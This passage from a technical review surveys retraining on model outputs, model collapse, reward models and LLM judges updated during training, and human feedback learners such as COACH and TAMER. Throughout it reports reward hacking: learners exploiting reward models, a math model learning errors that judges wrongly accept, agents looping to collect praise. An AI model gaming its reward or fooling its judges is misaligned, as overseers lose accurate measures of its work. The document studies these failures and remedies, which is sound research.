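*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes a simpler case, in which a model trains on its own predictions with no extra information or reward. The model fits a curve to noisy points, replaces the points with its own predictions, and fits again. The training penalizes complicated curves.

The data can be split into independent components, some smooth and some jagged. Each fit multiplies a component by

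d / (c + d),

where d is larger for components that the model can represent easily, and c sets how strongly training favors simple curves. Suppose the truth is a smooth trend of size 1, and noise has added a wiggle of size 0.5. Let c be 1, with d equal to 9 for the trend and 1 for the wiggle. Each fit then keeps 90% of the trend and 50% of the wiggle:

| Number of fits | Trend | Wiggle | Squared error |
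|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original data) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.424 |

The first retraining helps because it removes more noise than trend. After that, little noise is left, and each round mostly erodes the trend. Repeated copying moves the labels toward whatever the learner can represent most easily, so the wiggle would have disappeared first even if it had been real and the trend an error.

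Mobahi and colleagues prove results about a version in which c changes from round to round. Training finds the simplest curve that stays within a fixed error tolerance. As the predictions shrink, c rises, and eventually a flat line at zero is within that tolerance. In their example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the curve first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after the fourth fit.

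The proof does not cover ordinary neural networks, although very wide ones behave similarly to the models it describes. So Mobahi and colleagues also retrained image classifiers on their own predictions for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on new images rose at first and then fell, as the theory predicts.

Keeping some of the original data prevents the collapse. If every round in the example used the average of the original data and the latest predictions, the trend would settle at 0.82 and the wiggle at 0.17. The squared error would stay at 0.061, slightly worse than in the best round of pure copying but much better than in the later rounds.

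### Retraining with and without fresh data

The same question arises when developers train a language model on text that earlier versions wrote. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model that retrains each round on a mixture of real text and its own output. If the real text always comes from the same source, and the model learns the mixture perfectly, then

next gap = (share of the model's own text) × current gap,

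where the gap is the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the real source. With 10% real text, each round leaves 90% of the gap. About 35% remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. As with the weak anchor in the drift example, a small share of real text is enough, given time.

The gap can also close when the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on, the gap still goes to zero. If the share instead halves each round, starting at 1/2, about 29% of the original gap remains forever.

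Developers often keep old training data. Hardt shows that this slows the correction, because the fresh text added each round becomes a shrinking share of the pool. If 10% of each addition is real, halving the gap late in training takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the model has already had. If the model trains only on the latest mixture, halving the gap takes about seven rounds.

With no real text, the gap in Hardt's model stays the same because the model just reproduces its own output. Real models get worse because they learn from limited samples and don't fit them perfectly. For example, a word that should appear once in a thousand words has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand words. If the next model then gives that word zero probability, that model can never write it. Hardt cites studies by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues in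 which models trained repeatedly on generated data lost some of the original variety or degenerated in other ways, known as model collapse. Later studies he cites found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the process.

Iterated amplification falls between these cases. The copies' answers are model output, but the person adds new judgments every round. Those judgments could serve the same purpose as fresh real data, as long as the person's standard does not drift toward the model's.

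Hardt also extends the argument to performative prediction. A video platform, for example, may show a video more prominently because it expects people to watch it for longer, which itself increases watch time. In his model,

actual watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time.

Quality is the stable signal because the prediction cannot change it. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, repeated retraining makes the predictions converge to quality, even though quality has only a tenth of the weight in the formula. If β is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty for large ones. A suitable penalty makes them settle at 0.2 times quality. The best video still ranks first, but people watch every video for twice as long as predicted.

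In that case, the anchor preserves the ranking of the videos. That would be enough for a supervisor who wanted the learner to pick the better of two summaries, but not for the publisher who wanted 100 words.

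## Reward models and AI judges updated on the learner's outputs

Developers can check who won a Go game and, eventually, how long people watched a video. Summaries and stories have no such result, so developers need a judge. They usually train a reward model on people's comparisons or instruct a language model to grade the outputs. They can then keep the judge fixed or update it as the learner's outputs change.

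### Why a fixed reward model goes wrong

The publisher from the first section wants 100-word summaries, but its learner writes about 200 words. Suppose raters compare pairs of the learner's summaries, all between 150 and 250 words long. They always prefer the shorter one, so a reward model trained on their choices learns that shorter is better. This rule correctly predicts all of the raters' choices. But when the learner trains against the reward model, its summaries shrink to 100 words and then keep shrinking, perhaps to 20, because the reward model's training data included no summaries that were too short.

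*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better output. Strong optimization then pushes the learner toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is no longer a reliable guide to quality.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported an early case in the video game Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. When the researchers collected all the human labels at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. According to the paper, the agent reaches different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on the early ones captures only part of the true reward. A beginner often misses the ball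 and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained far more evidence about missing than about scoring. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

Fresh labels would help the publisher too. The raters want 100 words throughout, so when they compare summaries of 20 to 60 words, they will prefer the longer one. If the reward model trains only on these new choices, it learns that longer is better and may push the learner back past 100 words. If it also trains on the old choices, it can learn that the best length is between 60 and 150 words. The reward model changes only because the raters have judged different summaries.

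### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to keep from one round to the next. Each round had four steps:

1. The learner, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human labelers, picked the better response in each pair.
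3. A much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, trained on those labels.
4. The learner trained for 6,000 steps to raise the small model's score, with a mild penalty for moving away from its starting point.

They ran four rounds and regularly scored the learner's responses to 2,000 new instructions with both reward models, calling the large model's score the gold score. They used eight random seeds for each setting, except the one where the learner restarted every round with only the latest labels, which had four.

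In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the learner's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, a learner restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, regardless of which labels Wolf and colleagues had kept.

Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Keeping only the latest labels was still much better than stopping after one round. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the labels had four times as many as the one trained on only the latest. A third version kept the number of labels constant by sampling from every round. It did slightly better than using only the latest labels but worse than keeping them all, so the number of labels seems to have mattered more than their age.

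Restarting the learner each round, instead of continuing it, had a larger effect. A learner that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A restarted learner, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued learner's failure to entropy falling over so much training, which left its responses too similar for further training to improve them.

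This is a clear example of residue, because the learner did not recover from what the earlier reward model had taught it, even though the reward model had received new labels on the learner's bad outputs. Restarting the learner avoids the problem but discards progress, which limits how far the learner can improve. A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. This improved steadily on average but could not rescue the worst runs. Even in the best setting, the gains diminished after three rounds and the learner still exploited the reward model slightly.

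The same 7-billion-parameter model supplied every label and every gold score, so the labeling standard stayed the same. Only the set of outputs it judged changed, and this brought the small reward model closer to that fixed standard. The study shows the benefit of adapting which outputs the supervisor judges, but it cannot show whether a judge's standard would change over time. Human labelers, for example, might change their criteria after reading several rounds of outputs. The gold score also would not reveal flaws in the large model, since a learner that exploited such a flaw would appear to improve.

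Wolf and colleagues point out that their loop is a case of performative prediction, but the usual guarantee that retraining reaches a stable point does not cover it, because reinforcement learning can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the learner's outputs.

### One set of weights that writes, judges and repairs

Wang and colleagues suggest that when a learner and its judge both change, they often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. This suggestion is part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, so it needs separate evidence.

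Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied a setup in which one model is both learner and judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs by adjusting only a set of added weights, about 1% of the total. One version trained only on its programs' results in unit tests, which run a program and check its output. The other also used its programs to train the same added weights on two more tasks, picking the better of two programs and correcting a failing one after seeing the error message.

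Batjargal and Tomuro trained on 311 problems and tested on 100 others from the same collection, as well as on a separate benchmark, HumanEval:

| Training | Training programs that passed | New problems, same collection | HumanEval | Divergence from original | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4% | 79.6% | 0 | – |
| Tests only, round 5 | 67.2% | 63.6% | 79.6% | 0.0024 | about 180 |
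| With judging and repair, round 1 | 59.3% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 0.0003 | 185 |
| With judging and repair, round 5 | 65.7% | 62.8% | 77.1% | 0.0822 | 95 |
| With judging and repair, round 6 | 69.6% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 0.0957 | 86 |

The shared-weights version, trained with judging and repair, gained ten points on its training score, while its results on new problems stayed flat or fell. But the version trained only on tests also ended round 5 with a higher training score and almost no gain on new problems. The two versions differed most in how far they diverged from the original model. After five rounds, the shared-weights version had diverged about 34 times as far, despite a stronger penalty on divergence, and its programs were about half as long.

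These results come from one run of each version with a single random seed. The difference on HumanEval in round 5 is about four problems out of 164, which chance could easily produce. The divergence is too large to dismiss as chance, but its cause is uncertain because judging and repair added training updates to every round, and Batjargal and Tomuro did not run a tests-only version with the same number of updates.

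The study also provides little evidence about a judge that becomes more lenient, because unit tests always set the reward and the learner's own judgments never affected it. Judging had a weight of only 0.05 in the extra training, compared with 1.00 for repair, but even repair did not improve. The original model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs, and the final one fixed 3 of 36. The experiment does suggest that teaching a model to judge and repair can disturb how it writes, even when a program checks its answers.

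### When the judge sees the learner's answer first

The risk is greater when the judge's verdict is the reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school math problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou also checked the final answers against an answer key not used in training.

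After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs on 1,319 new problems. The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning to leave plenty of room for error, because

judge's acceptance rate − true accuracy ≤ 1 − true accuracy.

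A judge that accepted every answer would overstate a learner's accuracy by 80 points if the true accuracy were 20%, but by only 10 points if it were 90%. When the model was allowed to reason normally and started at 83.6% accuracy, the gap after training was 8.6 points.

The judge could have become more lenient as training changed the model, but that was not necessary to produce this result. Zhou gave the learner's wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after it. Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more of them. In the run with the smallest effect on the panel, the changes on the full set of problems were:

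| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same 4-billion-parameter model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Larger model from the same family | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama model | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma model | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The learner had come to make errors that many language models tend to overlook. Using the panel as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. The collapsed students similarly learned to produce text that their frozen teachers gave high scores. In both cases, the learner can fail at the intended task even if the supervisor's standard doesn't change.

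When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the learner's answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 0.719 of the trained learner's wrong answers. That fell to 0.012 when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the learner's answer still in view, and to accept only a match. This test used 128 problems, and the judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time.

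Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer biases the judge toward that answer unless the judge has already committed to its own. The new procedure also replaced a score with a strict matching rule, so the order of the steps may not explain all of the improvement. The judge now depends on its own ability to solve the problem. A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its error rate.

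This protection works poorly when the judge is weak. In a programming test, judges chose among 16 candidate programs for each problem. When they committed to their own solution first, overstatement fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be checked for an exact match, which rules out essays and summaries.

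Zhou also trained with a stricter reward, for which the judge solved each problem without seeing the learner's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward stopped the judge from accepting convincing errors, but the learner's accuracy stayed about the same. Training on its own judgments inflated a Gemma model's acceptance rate in three of five runs, but the rate did not rise in the other two, so the failure is not inevitable.

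### Rubrics rewritten during training

For open-ended writing, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A fixed rubric can stop being useful if the learner satisfies a criterion so reliably that it no longer separates good outputs from better ones, or if the learner finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem for a model that writes video scripts. The learner writes eight scripts for each request, and training compares each script's score with the group's average. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The program may replace only such criteria, at most three at a time. It keeps criteria on which every script scores badly, since they may describe something the learner still needs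 to learn.

In one example, all eight scripts included everything the request asked for, so the old criterion no longer distinguished between them. A new criterion, based on whether the ending explained the earlier clues, gave the learner something to improve. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it revealed that a ghost was really a fear of failure, which explained none of the supernatural events.

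*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on writing and roleplay, that uses a broader trigger for updates. Every five training steps, a separate language model called the designer reviews recent outputs and how they got their scores. It looks for undeserved high scores, failures that the rubric misses, and scores too similar to learn from. It makes changes only if the evidence points to a clear problem.

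The designer can change how the judge combines scores as well as which criteria it uses. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on each of five criteria but contains invented statistics. Adding a sixth criterion on which it scores zero lowers the average only to 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 from the original average instead lowers the score to 0.4, which gives the learner a much stronger incentive to stop inventing statistics.

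Before adopting a change, EvoRS scores the same recent responses with the current scoring system and several proposed ones. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the problem while preserving the scores of sound responses and the useful differences between them. If no proposal helps, it keeps the current system. RARE also rescores the same eight scripts, but for individual requests it checks only that the new criteria and scores have a valid form. In about a fifth of its replacement rounds, RARE still gave all eight scripts the same score. When it revises a rubric shared by many requests, it also requires the new scores to differ and limits how much their average may change.

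These checks catch many unhelpful changes, but they depend on language models to grade the outputs. If the model that proposes a criterion and the judge that applies it make the same mistake, the change can pass. The better evidence comes from tests that stayed the same throughout training. In the EvoRS experiments, three language models graded the final outputs on established benchmarks, and a separate audit counted known kinds of reward hacking:

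| Reward system | Writing quality | Roleplay quality | Hacking in writing | Hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric per request | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Final EvoRS system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – | – |

EvoRS improved on the untrained model by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay. It beat the better fixed rubric by under half a point in writing and by more than five points in roleplay. EvoRS also reduced hacking, which both fixed rubrics increased.

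In the last row, the developers skipped the rewriting and started with the finished reward system, which gave worse results on both tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward system has to change along with the learner. The order of the changes may have suited the learner's stages of progress, or the finished system may have failed because nobody repaired it once a new learner found its weaknesses. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

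RARE's results are averages over three types of video and four random seeds. A language model scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training rubric | Script quality |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric per request | 71.98 |
| New criteria that reward good qualities | 73.96 |
| New criteria that penalize flaws | 75.80 |
| Fixed shared rubric | 72.81 |
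| Revised shared rubric | 73.89 |
| Two other methods of changing rubrics | 70.37 and 71.61 |

Replacing criteria for individual requests gained up to 3.82 points, and revising the shared rubric gained 1.08. The two other methods, which Tian and colleagues adapted from earlier work, did worse than the fixed rubrics. Whether changing the rubric improves the learner therefore depends on which criteria change and what replaces them.

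GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and gave the scores in this table, so it may have favored scripts shaped by its own preferences. However, a second language model also preferred the scripts from the flaw-based version. Human readers compared 60 pairs without knowing which method had produced which script. They preferred the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the other version in 13, with nine undecided. Counting each undecided pair as half a win gives a preference of 70.8% for the flaw-based version, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%.

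Tian and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single revision to the shared rubric. They copied a partly trained learner and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one, using the same data and random settings. The advantage of the new rubric grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after twenty. The effect is small, but the design makes it unlikely that anything other than the revision caused it.

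The learner could also forget a criterion once it is replaced, since meeting it no longer earns a reward. To test this, Tian and colleagues had the learner write new scripts and graded them on the criteria that RARE had removed. At the end of the first pass through the training data, 86.6% of scripts still got full marks on these criteria, and at the end of training 90.4% did. Although all of the scripts had full marks when RARE removed the criteria, the lower scores don't necessarily show forgetting. If each script has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight will meet it about 66% of the time, so RARE will sometimes remove a criterion that the learner does not always meet. The rise during later training is better evidence that the learner retained what it had learned from the old criteria.

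Rewriting the rubric improved these learners' performance on the fixed benchmarks. But the benchmark scores never affected the training, so if the designer had been less careful or the run longer, nothing in the reward would have kept the learners close to the benchmarks' standards.

### Measuring drift in the judge

Several of these experiments measured different kinds of change. Batjargal and Tomuro measured how far the learner moved from its original behavior. Zhou measured how many wrong answers a judge accepted, and the frozen copy showed that this number can rise even when the judge doesn't change. Tian and colleagues measured whether the learner still met old criteria. Drift in the judge would mean that it graded the same output differently later in training.

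Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a way to measure this. They use the term semantic drift for a change in what a criterion means in practice while its wording stays the same. One cause they name is a judge that continues to train on the learner's new outputs. Developers would set aside a varied collection of responses before training and have the judge grade it again at intervals. For each criterion,

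drift = 1 − correlation between the judge's current and original scores.

Suppose the judge originally ranked five summaries from best to worst and later swaps the top two. The rank correlation is 0.9, so the drift is 0.1. If the correlation fell too far, developers would rewrite the rubric or ask people to check the judge. Shan and Shao say that nobody has validated the measure in an experiment. They also describe semantic drift itself as their synthesis of earlier findings, not an established result.

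The measure would miss two important problems. If a judge adds ten points to every response, the correlation stays at 1 and the drift at zero. This is harmless when training only compares responses with one another, but it matters when the judge accepts everything above a fixed score. The measure would also have shown no drift in Zhou's frozen judge, which kept the same standard while the learner found more wrong answers that the judge would accept. To catch both problems, developers would need to test the judge on the old responses and check the learner's new responses against an independent standard.

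## Experiments with people who train a learner by reward and correction

Developers can save a copy of an AI judge and use it to check later whether the judge's grading has changed. Experimenters can't do this with a person, but they can show different people the same action after different histories and compare their reactions.

### One step after three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. After each step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 to 50. The labels included a mild electric shock and scolding on the negative side, doing nothing at zero, and praise and treats on the positive side.

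The dog made three trips. On the last trip it always took a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On the first two it walked straight across the green ("bad"), took the same detour ("alright") or took the shortest permitted path ("good"). Participants knew from the start which kind of dog they had. The dog followed a script, so their feedback had no effect on it. These are their ratings of the first step of the last trip, which was the same for everyone:

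| Dog's first two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two dogs, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could also explain that decline. Fatigue can't easily explain this result, because all three groups rated the step at the same stage of a short session.

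MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. The means, standard deviations and test statistics are roughly what groups of 15 to 20 would produce, so the averages are imprecise. The positive mean for the bad dog is the least certain, because it is significant only in a one-sided test and is so far below the median that a minority must have punished the step quite strongly.

The ratings also don't show why people reacted as they did. They may have rewarded progress on purpose, or the detour may just have looked better after they had seen two walks across the green. Everyone had the same instructions about what to teach, so the experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's past behavior, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their standard.

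### How changing feedback can serve a fixed goal

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behavior. With the delivery robot's routes worth 0, 6 and 10, the feedback changes with the robot's habits as follows:

| How often it takes the flowers, detour and short path | V | Feedback on flowers | On detour | On short path |
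|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.2 | −0.2 | +5.8 | +9.8 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 5.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 7.4 | −7.4 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 9.9 | −9.9 | −3.9 | +0.1 |

The feedback for the detour changes from praise to punishment, as before, and praise for the short path fades because the robot has less left to improve. But in every row the short path scores 4 points more than the detour, and the detour scores 6 points more than the flowers, which matches the differences between their values.

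The learning rule that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), relies on these differences. After each action, it changes the learner's parameters by

learning rate × feedback × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the learner takes likely actions more often. Averaged over the actions it might take, the update is proportional to

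Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

The action probabilities in a given state always sum to 1, so the ∇π(s, a) terms sum to zero. V(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the average update. That update therefore points toward higher task reward, even if V has risen enough to change the sign of the feedback.

This argument assumes that the trainer's goal stays fixed, so she always values the routes at 0, 6 and 10. If she came to value the detour at 11, her feedback could still take the form of an advantage, and the robot would learn the detour just as reliably.

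The guarantee is only for a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Suppose the fast route crosses a narrow bridge. Crossing successfully is worth 10 and falling off is worth −10, while a safe detour is worth 6. If the robot falls off half the time, the bridge is worth 0 on average, so advantage feedback discourages the robot from driving onto it until it can cross successfully more than 80% of the time. If it gives up on the bridge before then, it gets no more practice and stays with the detour. A trainer who saw the bridge's potential might praise the attempts anyway, but her feedback would then no longer be the advantage.

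### Where people depart from the advantage

The advantage model fails for the dog that took the detour on all three trips. The detour was no better or worse than that dog's usual behavior, so its advantage was about zero, yet people gave it feedback of −18.3. They may have compared the detour with the behavior they wanted instead of with the dog's past behavior. They may also have been annoyed, since the scripted dog had already ignored their feedback on two trips.

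The match for the bad dog is also less exact than it appears. Strictly, Q is calculated as if the dog goes back to its usual habits after the step. A first step around the green deserves praise only if the trainer expects the dog to keep going around it.

These departures don't necessarily break the guarantee. The proof still holds if the trainer adds or subtracts the same amount for every action in a given state. If people took 18 points off everything the dog could have done, the deduction would cancel out just as V does. The experiment can't show whether they did, because it measured reactions to only one step after each history. To check the guarantee's assumption, researchers would need people to rate several different steps that the same dog could take after the same history.

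In one experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 41 people trained another scripted dog to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. The dog improved over four "game days" and then performed perfectly for seven. On a scale from −1 to 1, praise for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged 0.43 on day 12, when the advantage of a correct step would have been zero. Feedback for the dog that always took the detour averaged −0.37 on the same scale.

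People's feedback was lower than the advantage when the learner had settled on wrong behavior, and higher when it had settled on right behavior. They seem to respond to improvement while also holding a lasting opinion of the action itself.

On day 12 the dog also walked in a circle, taking three correct steps along the path and then three through the garden back to the start. The ratings for the whole circle added up to about 0.19. If the correct steps earned about 0.43 each, the other three must have totaled about −1.1, so people still ranked the steps in the right order. The proof also requires the sizes of the differences to be right, which this experiment can't establish.

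To give advantage feedback, a trainer also has to know how the learner usually behaves. Participants judged the dog's ability well, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their ratings and its true ability. They judged its day-to-day improvement less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.49.

### Praise that pays for going in circles

What the learner acquires depends on how its algorithm interprets the feedback. The simplest choice is to treat praise as a reward and collect as much of it as possible. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for each of three correct steps, 1 for entering the house, and nothing for a step back. The learner counts each later reward at 90% of the one before. Going straight home is then worth

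0.5 + 0.45 + 0.41 + 0.73 ≈ 2.1.

Stepping forward and back forever is worth 2.6, so the learner never goes home. If the trainer scolds each backward step with −0.2, the loop is worth only 1.7 and the problem disappears. But a more patient learner, which counts later rewards at 99%, would still prefer the loop by about 15 to 2.5. (Potential-based reward shaping prevents such loops by design.)

Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such loops. They showed 39 people 24 dogs, each making a single move, and asked them to rate every move. They asked separately which combinations of scolding and treats a dog would find worthwhile. By these answers, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The result was much the same when the rating scale offered only physical treatment, such as taps and biscuits, or only words.

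Some of these loops came from a habit the researchers had not predicted. Sixteen people praised dogs for moving to any square on the path, even in the wrong direction. Eleven of them had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

People might remove the loops once a learner starts to exploit them. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 180 people spend ten game days training virtual dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Four of the six types of dog tried to collect as much reward as possible. The other two treated feedback as a message about which behavior the trainer wanted.

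All six types of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the two that interpreted feedback as a message consistently went into the house. The other four paced along the path collecting praise. Their trainers did not reduce the praise, and gave slightly more to the dogs that were best at planning how to collect it. The result was similar when the dogs made no random moves. When the researchers drew the learners as children, people again had more success with the types that interpreted feedback as a message.

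A simulated trainer with a better strategy, giving a reward only for reaching the house and punishing mistakes, could teach all six types. The participants had a reason to look for a better strategy, because the instructions promised them a bonus that depended on how well the dog did alone afterward. Ten days of at most ten steps each may have been too short for them to find one.

The trainer of a pacing dog still wants it to go into the house, so the pacing is not a compromise the two reached by adapting to each other. The trainers in these experiments adjusted their feedback to how well the dog was doing, but not to how the dog interpreted that feedback.

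### Praise as a lasting verdict

TAMER avoids most loops by ignoring future feedback. It predicts how the trainer would rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. This method can fail when the trainer praises improvement.

Suppose the delivery robot's trainer gives the detour +6 a few times, then stops giving feedback once it becomes routine. When the robot first tries the short path, she gives it +4, because it is only 4 points better than the detour the robot now usually takes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes the original TAMER as updating only when the trainer gives nonzero feedback. TAMER's prediction for the detour therefore stays at +6, and the robot goes back to it. The trainer's standard has not changed, but her early praise still affects the robot's choice.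 The people who trained the virtual dog would probably have prevented this, because they punished a routine detour instead of giving no feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled physical robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total, then taught it to drive toward the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this once, and it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

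COACH learned all five behaviors tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that required combining skills. The trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH is built for, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary users.

A simulation provides a fairer comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each of three learning rules 99 times with each of three kinds of programmed feedback, in a larger version of the dog's world:

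| Learning rule | Reward only for the task itself | Fixed rating of each action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which collects reward | Learned well | Failed because of loops | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts |
| TAMER (simplified) | Sometimes failed | Learned fastest | Bad at first, and 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also affected earlier actions | Learned well | Learned fastest |

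Each rule did best with the kind of feedback it assumes. COACH was the least sensitive to feedback that didn't match its assumption, though this experiment used exact advantage values, and people's feedback is not exact.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. People could train an agent in the video game Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. To need less feedback, the program reuses old praise, adjusting for how much more or less likely the learner now is to take the same action. The learner always takes its most likely action, so that the trainer can see clearly what it has learned, but the adjustment assumes that it picks actions at random according to their probabilities. Old praise for an intermediate step could therefore keep influencing the learner after the trainer has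 started to punish that step.

### Praise as a message

The learners that people taught successfully in Ho and colleagues' experiments work differently. They start with a list of behaviors that the trainer might want and update the probability of each one:

P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × Πᵢ P(feedbackᵢ | stateᵢ, actionᵢ, target).

A learner that treats praise as evidence that a step is correct has no reason to go in circles, because more praise for the same step only makes it more certain that the step is correct.

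But the formula assumes that feedback depends on the action and the target, not on how the learner usually behaves. Suppose the delivery robot starts with even odds that the target is the detour or the short path, and its model gives a 90% chance of praise for a correct action and 10% for a wrong one. Each time the trainer praises the detour, the odds that the detour is the target rise by a factor of nine. After three rounds of praise they are 729 to 1, and the trainer must scold the robot for the detour three times to bring them back to even.

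A learner that knew its trainer praised any improvement would not make this mistake. While the learner is still driving through the flowers, the trainer is equally likely to praise the detour under either target, so the praise does not change the learner's odds between them.

Ho and colleagues' experiments did not test this weakness. In their small world, the only direct route that avoided the garden was the target route, so trainers had no acceptable second-best route to praise.

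### One algorithm for three kinds of feedback

Because people give feedback in different ways, Shah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that works whether the feedback is the task's immediate reward, the advantage, or a 1 for each action that matches the target and a 0 otherwise. They show that the original COACH can fail because it does not discount later rewards. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10 a step later, and another gives 10 at once. If the trainer counts a reward one step later at half its value, the routes are worth 9 and 10, and she wants the learner to take the second. COACH adds up the rewards without discounting, gets 14 and 10, and learns the first.

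Their version, E-COACH, adds the discount and lets each piece of feedback affect all the learner's earlier actions in the same attempt. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. For immediate reward and the advantage, it may end at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some change to the policy would still improve it. For feedback that marks actions as right or wrong, they also conclude that the learner ends up close to the target. They assume here that E-COACH comes close to the best policy for collecting that feedback, which convergence to a local optimum does not guarantee.

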